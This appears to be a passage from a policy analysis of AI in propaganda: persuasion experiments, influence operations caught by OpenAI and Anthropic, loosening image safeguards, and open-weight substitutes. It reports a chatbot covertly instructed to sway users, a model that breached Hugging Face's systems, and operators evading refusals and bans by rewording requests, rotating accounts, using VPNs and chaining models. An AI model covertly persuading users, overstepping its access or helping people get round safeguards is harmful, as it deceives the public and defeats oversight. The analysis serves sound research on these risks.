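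Wack, Ehrett and colleagues came closer to a measurement in *Generative propaganda* (2025), which compared a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. AI seems to have increased the amount of propaganda without making it less persuasive. But the study covered only one site, and other changes at the same time, such as a change in its budget, could explain part of the growth.

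The uplift from having any language model also differs from the uplift from having the newest one. The operators Anthropic caught running influence operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable or Mythos models. Writing fake comments doesn't require the best model, so releasing a stronger one may add little to that work. It could help more if operators want agents to run a whole campaign.

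### Persuasion in experiments

A chatbot can change people's political opinions if they agree to talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

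The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points. An earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. A month after the chat, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were only 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added about 0.4 points. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

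The researchers trained a scoring model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight (downloadable) model. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. A developer that tests a small model only as released could therefore underestimate how persuasive a propagandist could make it. Withholding the largest models would also prevent less persuasion than their size suggests.

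*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) reported experiments on real elections in which the size of the effect varied by country. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, which may explain why they moved less.

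Later experiments used harder tests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, measured by whether people gave up a bonus or did a tedious clicking task to raise money. Google's manipulation studies found smaller effects on petitions and donations.

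### Persuasion in ordinary use

These effects may not carry over to people who can scroll past. In the experiments, researchers choose the subject and pay participants, who spend several minutes with the chatbot. No one argues the other side, and the final survey usually follows immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have been interested. However, unlike most voters, they had already signed up for a study.

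Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and people in one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

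The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread) over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter it, but only a third had after five weeks. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, only 60% had seen any mention of the subject, even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

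A lack of openings to raise the subject can't fully explain why the hidden version had a smaller effect. If it affected only the 60% who saw a mention, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations on average (0.034 divided by 0.6), which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a discussion of household budgets is also a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to changing somebody's mind.

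The experiment is better evidence about a company that slants its own chatbot than about a propagandist with fake accounts. A propagandist's bot can approach people and argue openly, but they have to answer. Suppose bots contact 100,000 voters and 2% stay for a full conversation. If those 2,000 people move by 10 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.2 points. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, the average falls to 0.08 points. Experiments on people who have agreed to talk can't show whether the real share who would stay is 2%, 20% or close to zero.

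An operator can get more people to answer by impersonating someone they know. Anthropic found that people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist. The agent copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

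Anthropic rated this operation 2 on a scale of how widely content spreads, because it found the group's material only on the group's own outlets and accounts. That scale doesn't measure what impersonating a trusted friend might achieve in private. The case also doesn't show that the impersonation changed anyone's mind.

### Reach

When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not solve the problem of distribution. OpenAI (2025) later measured the audience of an operation that used an AI newsreader. The operation's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but its main X account had 172 followers, and OpenAI found no sign that others had shared the videos or that news outlets had cited them.

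The operations with the widest reach in the table used outlets that already had an audience. The coordinator in the Central African Republic had a radio station, and the Iranian operators had editors willing to publish their articles. One outlet that carried those articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The same operators' social media comments attracted few likes or replies. Across the 30 operations it has exposed, OpenAI has found that those that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

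The Russian operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI had rated 5. Its operators said they had sent Peruvian schools a fake email from an education authority that told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Peruvian and Polish outlets reported on such an event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. In Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny the claim.

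AI played a small part in this success. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content, and local researchers who did not know their employer was Russian wrote much of the think tank's material. ChatGPT helped with some fake documents and with scripts for recordings. But sending schools a fake email does not require a language model, and LKM's operation, which used AI far more heavily, found almost no audience.

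The ratings are rough. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3, although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. It gave the Malaysian operation a 2 for spreading across several platforms without breaking out. The operators' own claims are even less reliable. The Malaysian platform's software showed millions of views or likes for one politician's account, which Anthropic could not verify, and the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

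### The Talarico video and the 2026 midterms

A fake video can reach a large audience without an editor's help. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

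By the next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's account, explains that a new claim often circulates before any reliable source has examined it, so a chatbot that searches the web finds only the falsehood. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

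This kind of uplift depends little on a model's ability to write or argue. Storm-1516 may not even have intended to influence the chatbots. A developer that tested Gemini or Copilot for manipulation might miss the problem, because it doesn't require the chatbot to manipulate anyone. A more useful test before release would be to give the product a new false claim and check whether it warns users that the claim is poorly sourced.

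The video clearly reached people, but its effect on the election is much harder to establish. The view count doesn't show how many viewers could vote in Texas or how many believed the accusation. Brandt wrote just before the 3 November vote, but even the result could not show the video's effect, because nobody can observe how Texans would have voted without it.

In another campaign that election year, the Chinese operators who blamed data centres for electricity prices wrote about a real local dispute and linked to legitimate news stories, but most of their posts attracted little or no engagement. The two cases suggest that an occasional fake can spread widely while routine AI-written commentary usually does not, though two cases can't show how often either happens. OpenAI also had its own reason to publicise the Chinese campaign, since it sells a product that depends on data centres.

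### What the companies can't see

DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but doubts that this changes public opinion. The low ratings of most operations and the weak effect of hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment support this doubt. But an operation can do harm without changing opinion. The fake recording in Bolivia made a government respond during protests, and the impersonation of the Iranian activist could have endangered his contacts if their profiles had leaked.

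The companies also see only the operations they catch. Josh Goldstein, who led the 2023 study of language models and propaganda, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into an early OpenAI report. Careless operators are easier to find, and the Russians behind the Latin American operation gave themselves away partly by using ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI has also found that one Chinese programme of covert operations emphasises downloaded models, which developers can't monitor.

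Early detection can make an operation look weaker than it would have become. Anthropic banned LKM's account before the network could build a real audience, so its rating of 2 partly reflects how early Anthropic caught it. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases for publication, so the average rating of those cases would probably overstate the reach of ordinary misuse. The published reports give no way to tell which of these opposing biases is larger.

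The evidence therefore supports DiResta's doubt about the operations that companies have caught, but it doesn't show that AI propaganda fails in general. The only firm conclusion it supports is that people with few resources can now do production work that used to need a staff.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers already hold some of the records needed to measure how much AI increases an influence operation's output, because operators ask chatbots for help with progress reports, staff appraisals and pay scales. If developers shared anonymised versions of these records, researchers could compare output per worker before and after an operation adopted AI, and against similar operations that did not adopt it. This would provide better evidence than a study of one website.

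Field experiments could measure how well messages persuade people who are free to ignore them. Researchers could recruit volunteers for a general study of social media and have clearly harmless test accounts approach them in an ordinary feed over several weeks. They would count everyone the accounts approached, including those who scrolled past, and explain the deception afterwards. Velez and colleagues' work shows that such a study is feasible, but it covered one low-profile issue, and participants had chosen to use the chatbot.

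Platforms could supply the missing data on exposure. X could tell researchers how many people saw the Talarico video, how many of them were in Texas, and how long they watched. Researchers could then survey people who saw it shortly before the account was suspended and similar people who opened the app shortly afterwards and missed it. A difference between the two groups' answers would be much better evidence of an effect than a view count.

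Investigators could also estimate how many operations they miss. Suppose a developer finds 40 operations, independent researchers find 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer has found 10 of the researchers' 25, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all operations, there are about 100 in total, and 45 are on neither list. Biologists use this method to count animals. It works only if the two searches are independent, and investigators often share tips, as OpenAI did with Anthropic about a Kenyan operation. Sharing increases the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also too low if some operations are hard for everyone to find.

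Developers deciding whether to release a model also need to compare it with other models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design. Researchers randomly assigned people to be persuaded by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 or Grok 4, or to watch an unrelated video. Adding the best downloadable models to such a test would show how much more persuasive a new model is than the ones propagandists can already run themselves.

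## Whether competition has weakened safeguards in practice

Several developers now let users make political images that they blocked in 2024, so some safeguards have weakened. It is harder to establish that competition caused this. In the race models, a company has a reason to cut its safeguards when a rival does, but companies also respond to users, governments and new evidence about harm.

Competition could lead a company to launch a product sooner or with weaker safeguards. The history of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, suggests that these two effects don't always occur together.

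### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 as a free iPhone app on 30 September 2025. Users typed a short description and received a ten-second video, usually within five minutes. Google had introduced its video generator, Veo 3, in mid-2025, and Meta had recently launched Vibes, where people make and share short AI-generated videos.

Three former OpenAI employees said Sora's launch did not surprise them, given the pressure from investors, according to Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'*. One of them, an engineer, thought it was the right business decision and said, "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have." Another feared that companies competing over AI video would bend their rules to keep up.

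The engineer's remark is unusually direct testimony that competition influenced a release, though it comes from someone who had left the company and may not have taken part in the decision. It also explains only why OpenAI launched the app, not whether OpenAI weakened the safeguards to compete. A comparison with other products suggests the opposite.

In CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. xAI's Grok allowed all fifteen, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half. Sora was the strictest, showing only real people who had opted in. OpenAI made celebrity videos even harder to produce in the weeks after Sora's launch.

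OpenAI also put a moving watermark on every video, attached provenance metadata and kept a search tool that could trace a video back to Sora. Reality Defender, a detection company, still made deepfakes with the app within a day of its release. Three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though the watermark was visible.

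The rules on public figures also did little to stop false news about anyone else. NewsGuard tested Sora with 20 false claims that circulated between 24 September and 10 October (Rubinson and Chomnalez, *OpenAI’s Sora*, 2025). Sora made realistic videos for 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five, including three about fraud in Moldova's election. OpenAI replied that such videos appeared to break its rules and that it acted when it detected misuse.

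NewsGuard had left out six recent claims about named officials because OpenAI's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. If it had included them and Sora had refused all six, Sora would have produced videos for 16 of 26 claims (62%) instead of 16 of 20 (80%). Both rates are high, but the test covered only Sora, so it can't show whether rival products were safer or whether OpenAI would have released a safer version of Sora under less competitive pressure.

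OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026, less than seven months after launching it. The closure is evidence of caution only if misuse was one of the reasons, since companies also close products that cost too much or attract too few users. It does suggest that Sora had less commercial value than the company's former employees had assumed when they explained why it hurried to launch.

### Political images in 2024 and 2025

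Image generators have a longer history, and researchers have tested them more often. In January 2024 OpenAI promised that its DALL·E image generator would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. Before that year's European elections, Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* found that two of the largest providers were not following measures they had recently announced. A company's published rules are therefore an unreliable baseline for judging whether its safeguards later weakened.

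Tests of the products give better evidence. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on four image generators and obtained election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney, which is made by an independent company, had the highest rate, at 65%. Verdict reported that ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates.

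On 13 August 2024, xAI added an image generator with few restrictions to Grok. Within a week, NewsGuard had compared it with two competitors on 20 prompts based on false news stories. *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) reports that Grok made misleading images for 16 of the prompts, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for 2. Michigan Public (2024) ran a separate comparison that month, in which Grok produced a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box and ChatGPT refused to make one.

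Competition does not appear to have lowered standards quickly before the 2024 US presidential election. In the month before the vote, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main tickets (Greene et al., 2025). Midjourney had announced in March that it would block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

OpenAI changed course in March 2025, seven months after Grok's launch and more than four months after the election, when it released a new image generator inside ChatGPT that could depict public figures unless they asked to be left out. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the change in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argues that a laboratory's employees shouldn't decide what other people may create. She thinks companies fixate on hypothetical harms, undervalue small everyday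 benefits, such as a joke between friends, and rarely count what people lose when a model refuses. She also says that better technical controls let OpenAI replace blanket refusals with narrower ones.

Jang's essay explaining the launch to the public doesn't mention rivals, but a company is unlikely to admit in such an essay that it followed a competitor. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have felt pressure from xAI and other competitors with fewer restrictions. Jang's explanation and The Decoder's could both be true, since a company that loses users to a less restrictive product will find arguments for user freedom more persuasive.

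Google's case fits the competitive explanation slightly better. Its Gemini chatbot was among the most restrictive in the Tow Center's tests until October 2025, when Google released a new image model that would make realistic pictures of Biden, Trump and Musk. By then, most of its main rivals (xAI, Meta and OpenAI) already allowed at least some such images. But a more permissive political climate could have produced the same sequence.

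### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. It tested AI products between February and August 2026 and repeated the image tests in October. The researchers began with false stories that recur in American elections, such as rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and ballots that appear after the polls close.

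In the first part of the study, the researchers posed as people who believed these stories and asked six chatbots about them. All six rejected the stories, even when pressed. But half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

The researchers then asked the chatbots for help producing fake evidence. Most declined to write 100 prompts for deceptive images, saying that this would spread disinformation. Grok wrote them, although it warned that some could lead to civil unrest. It explained that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In a later test, it still wrote the prompts but no longer gave this explanation.

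All six image generators produced convincing fakes in the spring. These included images of a person pushing a stack of ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise fake images as AI-generated, even when they had made the images themselves.

The researchers ran the image prompts again in October. The table combines the results from Ahmed (2026), *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, and EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

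| Company | Spring 2026 | October 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT sometimes made realistic fakes, and its fast version was laxer than its slow one | ChatGPT drew cartoons instead of realistic fakes, and the gap between the versions had closed | Safer |
| Google | Gemini put a visible watermark on its images | Gemini made more realistic images with only an invisible watermark | Easier to misuse |
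| Meta | Meta AI refused to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting | Meta AI made the order, with some garbled text | Easier to misuse |
| The other three | Made convincing fakes | Made convincing fakes | Little change |

Because the same institute used the same prompts both times, these results are more informative than a comparison of tests by different groups. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. A model can answer the same request differently on different days, so chance could partly explain why Meta AI refused to produce one executive order in April but produced it in October. The loss of Gemini's visible watermark and ChatGPT's consistent use of cartoons are harder to explain by chance.

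*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported the October results. Its title fits Google and Meta but not OpenAI, which improved, though probably only narrowly. Six days after the results were published, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

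These findings are compatible if OpenAI tightened its rules on fake evidence about voting while continuing to allow pictures of politicians. The Brennan Center's published examples mostly concern ballots and official documents, whereas NewsGuard asked about candidates, whom OpenAI has allowed users to depict since March 2025. NewsGuard's result is far above the 10% it recorded for DALL·E 3 in August 2024. The two tests used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't give the exact size of the change, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the prompts alone.

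The October results are evidence against the idea that competition weakens every company's safeguards at the same time. OpenAI, Google and Meta faced much the same market between April and October, but OpenAI became stricter about fake ballots while Google and Meta became laxer.

Competition may instead weaken the safeguards that bother ordinary users. Suppose a million people use an image generator in a day, and ten of them want a realistic picture of ballot fraud. By refusing those ten, the company loses at most ten users. A visible watermark annoys many of the million, and some of them will move to a product without one. A ban on pictures of politicians bothers fewer people than a watermark but more than the ballot refusals, because people enjoy making jokes about politicians. This would explain why Google dropped the visible watermark, why OpenAI and Google both relaxed their rules on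 public figures, and why OpenAI could become stricter about ballots without losing many users. It doesn't explain Meta's executive order, which few customers can have wanted.

Chatbots' answers about the news have also become less reliable. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of NewsGuard's news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Competition could have contributed, because a chatbot that declines to answer looks worse than one that tries. But a chatbot can also repeat a falsehood because it searched the web and found nothing better, as happened with the Talarico video. A rise in errors is therefore weaker evidence of relaxed safeguards than a company's decision to allow requests its chatbot used to refuse.

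### Voice Engine

In 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording, but held it back from general release. It did so even though voice cloning was already cheap and it could have argued that one more tool would add little to the danger. A New Orleans magician who made a fake robocall in Biden's voice that January said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

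The simplest version of the race argument doesn't predict this decision, but a version in which the pressure to release depends on what a company loses by waiting might. People subscribed to ChatGPT to write, study and program, and few were likely to leave because it couldn't imitate their relatives. Video looked far more valuable in 2025. One of the former employees who spoke about Sora described it as a social media frontier that OpenAI wanted to own.

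The harm from a cloned voice is also easier to recognise than the harm from a misleading picture. The consultant who commissioned the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A company that had supplied the voice would have received very bad publicity in an election year, even if it wasn't held legally responsible. OpenAI may therefore have held the tool back to protect its reputation, to protect voters, or both.

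### Restraint over hacking

Some developers have made larger sacrifices to reduce a different danger. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the risk of cyberattacks. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up part of the improvement but still released a model that was much better at hacking.

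OpenAI and Moonshot both had strong rivals when they made these decisions, so competition doesn't always stop companies from being cautious. One explanation is that companies hold back when they think the danger is severe. OpenAI's October 2025 rules for images and video are consistent with this explanation. The company let ChatGPT users make pictures of many politicians but blocked Sora from depicting politicians without their consent, saying that realistic video and audio raised greater concerns about deception.

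If that explanation is right, developers who came to see influence operations as a severe danger might restrain propaganda tools too, even if competition did not weaken. A clear case of AI changing an election result might persuade them, as might better experiments on persuasion outside the laboratory.

However, hacking also differs from propaganda in that its victims can include the model's developer, the developer's customers and the government, all of whom can identify the damage and complain. OpenAI slowed Astra after another of its models breached Hugging Face's systems. American officials had also begun to take part in decisions about access to the most capable models, mainly because of cyberattacks. OpenAI may therefore have acted under pressure that doesn't exist for propaganda, whatever it believed about the severity of each danger.

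Moonshot could also remove cyberattack material and still sell a good programming model. Developers can't remove persuasive writing in the same way because too much of a model's ordinary work involves it.

Competition could also influence which dangers a company treats as severe. OpenAI relaxed its image rules in March 2025 and removed persuasion from its safety framework in April. Those decisions may have been independent, and the company had respectable arguments for both. But a company under pressure to release has a reason to conclude that a danger is small, especially if the harm is hard to measure. Staff could then sincerely believe that competition played no part in their decision, even though it had affected how they judged the evidence.

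### Explanations other than competition

Users complain about refusals, and some of their complaints are justified. Jang mentions that the older image model refused to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make someone heavier, which implied that there was something offensive about these features. A company with no competitors might fix such refusals to please its customers. In practice, the wish to please customers overlaps with competitive pressure, because an annoyed user matters more to a company when there is a good alternative.

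The political climate has become more permissive. In February 2024, AI companies and platforms signed an accord in Munich to protect elections from deceptive AI content. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the Brennan Center study, told Hendrix that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent reports on progress. He thinks the changed political environment has eased the pressure on companies. The timing is consistent with his view. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, OpenAI relaxed its image rules in March, and Google relaxed its rules in October.

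Politicians also started using the tools. In autumn 2025 Andrew Cuomo ran an AI-generated advertisement in his campaign for mayor of New York, Trump mocked Democratic leaders with an AI video, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, answered with videos of JD Vance. CJR argues that such uses make it easier for companies to justify relaxing their rules. A company would find it awkward to ban as deceptive something that the president and his opponents were both doing openly.

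Safeguards cost money, since a company has to pay people to write rules, test models, answer appeals and investigate abuse. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, reviewed six social media platforms. According to EconoTimes, the review found that the platforms had moved some election oversight from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and users. That would save money, but it would also please politicians who dislike fact-checkers. The review covered platforms, so it is only indirect evidence about the companies that build image generators.

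Developers may also have concluded that the danger was smaller than they had feared. PolitiFact judged that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the 2024 campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the federal government's response to a hurricane. The Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A company could reasonably relax its restrictions based on that record.

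The record of 2024 is less reassuring than it seems because safeguards were in place at the time. OpenAI alone refused a quarter of a million requests for images of the candidates in a month. Most of the people asking were probably joking, but no one can tell from that election what would have happened if every image generator had been as permissive as Grok. A company that removes a safeguard because little harm occurred while it was in place may be making a mistake.

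### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, and the companies hold most of the records that could test the predictions.

| Explanation | Useful records | What they would show if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Messages and minutes from launch decisions, and the dates of rivals' launches | Staff discuss a rival's product, and rules loosen soon after rivals launch, whoever is in government |
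| User complaints | Complaint logs and cancelled subscriptions | The company relaxes the rules that annoy most people, even where no rival offers an alternative |
| Political climate | Contacts with officials, and the rules applied in each country | Rules loosen in the United States after the change of government and stay strict elsewhere |
| Cost | Budgets and staffing for safety work | The company cuts expensive human review and keeps cheap automatic filters |
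| Changed beliefs about harm | Risk assessments from before and after the 2024 election | Estimates of harm fall before the rules change, and rise again after a serious incident |

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of whether competition weakened safeguards. A message that proposed dropping a watermark because a competitor had none would be much stronger evidence than a public essay about creative freedom. Courts and regulators can sometimes obtain such documents, and former employees can describe them. Investigators would still need the full record of a decision, since one message expressing worry about a rival doesn't prove that competition determined the outcome.

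Without the companies' help, outsiders can study whether safeguards weaken after a rival launches a laxer product. Suppose researchers send the same 100 prompts to one company's image generator every month from the United States and from Germany. A rival launches a laxer product in America in June and in Germany in December. By July, the number of fakes the company's generator makes has risen from 20 to 35 in America but only from 20 to 22 in Germany. Changes the company made everywhere, such as a new model or a lower estimate of harm, would explain about 2 of the 15 extra American fakes. The other 13 must have a cause specific to America, which could be the rival or American politics. If the German number then jumps in January, just after the rival arrives there, the rival becomes the more likely cause.

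The Brennan Center's two rounds of tests are a start on this kind of work, but they were months apart, and several companies released new models in between. Running the same prompts every month, several times each to allow for chance, would show whether a company changed its safeguards before or after its rivals did. The researchers would have to keep some prompts secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to refuse those requests and few others.

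## Whether one developer's restraint changes what propagandists can obtain

The former OpenAI engineer who said someone else would have released Sora was making a common argument against restraint. If propagandists can get an equivalent tool elsewhere, a developer that holds back loses customers without protecting anyone. The argument assumes a substitute is available when it matters, and that propagandists are able and willing to use it. Both assumptions are often true of tools that write text, but less safe for new capabilities and for operators with little money or skill.

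### How far open models trail closed ones

The most important substitutes are open-weight models, because nobody can ban a propagandist from using a model they have already downloaded. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models that the public could use. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights.)

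Raschka measures the lag between open and closed models using an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counts from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Kimi's weights came out 64 days later, on 4 November. No better open model followed, so the lag kept growing and reached 93 days on 3 December.

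By then Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368, which no open model had matched. Closed models reached Kimi's level 93 days before Kimi did, but that gap isn't a forecast of when an open model will catch up with the newest closed one. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other calculations give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to well-known tests. If so, open models may be further behind on real work than their public scores suggest.

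Raschka's figure covers only language models. Video generators and voice-cloning tools are often separate systems with different training data, so their lags could differ considerably. Even among language models, the lag depends on the ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the lag for hacking was roughly twice Raschka's figure.

The lag could be shorter for persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues used extra training to make a small downloadable model about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Voice cloning arguably had no lag in 2024, when a magician could fake President Biden's voice for $1 while OpenAI was withholding Voice Engine. The lag for video is harder to guess. Training a good generator takes a lot of footage and computing power, but a propagandist may need only a few seconds that look real on a phone.

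Propagandists also don't need the best model, only one good enough for the job. Mozilla judges that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take less than about eight hours. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Open models' lag behind closed ones hardly matters for such tasks, which include writing fake comments.

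### What operators use, and what they do after a ban

Many operators already combine several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as a growing pattern, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the operators OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the work. Some had ChatGPT write instructions that appeared to be for another company's video generator. Anthropic thinks one operator probably used Claude, which doesn't generate images, to write image descriptions for another company's image generator. OpenAI has connected an actor it had banned to an operation that Anthropic later found on Claude.

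This doesn't prove that operators can easily replace one model with another. An operator who uses one model for scripts and another for video may need both. The operator could probably find another writer if the first model refused, but might have to accept worse video or do without if every good video generator refused.

Bans and refusals often fail to end an operation. Operators have come back to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned them, and one rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both found others using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach services unavailable in their countries. When a model refuses a request, some operators reword it in blander terms.

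Some propagandists carry on without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal had not stopped the campaign, although the posts OpenAI could find attracted almost no attention.

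An operator without access to a modern AI model may instead copy existing articles, which is free and which no AI developer can prevent. When OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website of a sham Russian-run institute, it found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Companies have much less evidence about downloaded models because they cannot see how those models are used. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The New York Times' report on networks of AI agents built on Chinese models is further evidence that some operators have switched to such models.

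Operators can also look for a less strict model. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes tests of eight language models. Testers got all eight to produce material that broke the rules, but some resisted far better than others, and an open model whose safety training had been removed resisted least. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia expect sophisticated operators to choose different models for different jobs. The tests measured how often each model complied, not how useful its answers would be to a propagandist.

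Yet operators who could download a Chinese model for free still go to some trouble to use American ones. They must find the American services better or more convenient, so losing access would hinder them somewhat. But this evidence doesn't cover operators who have switched completely to a downloaded model.

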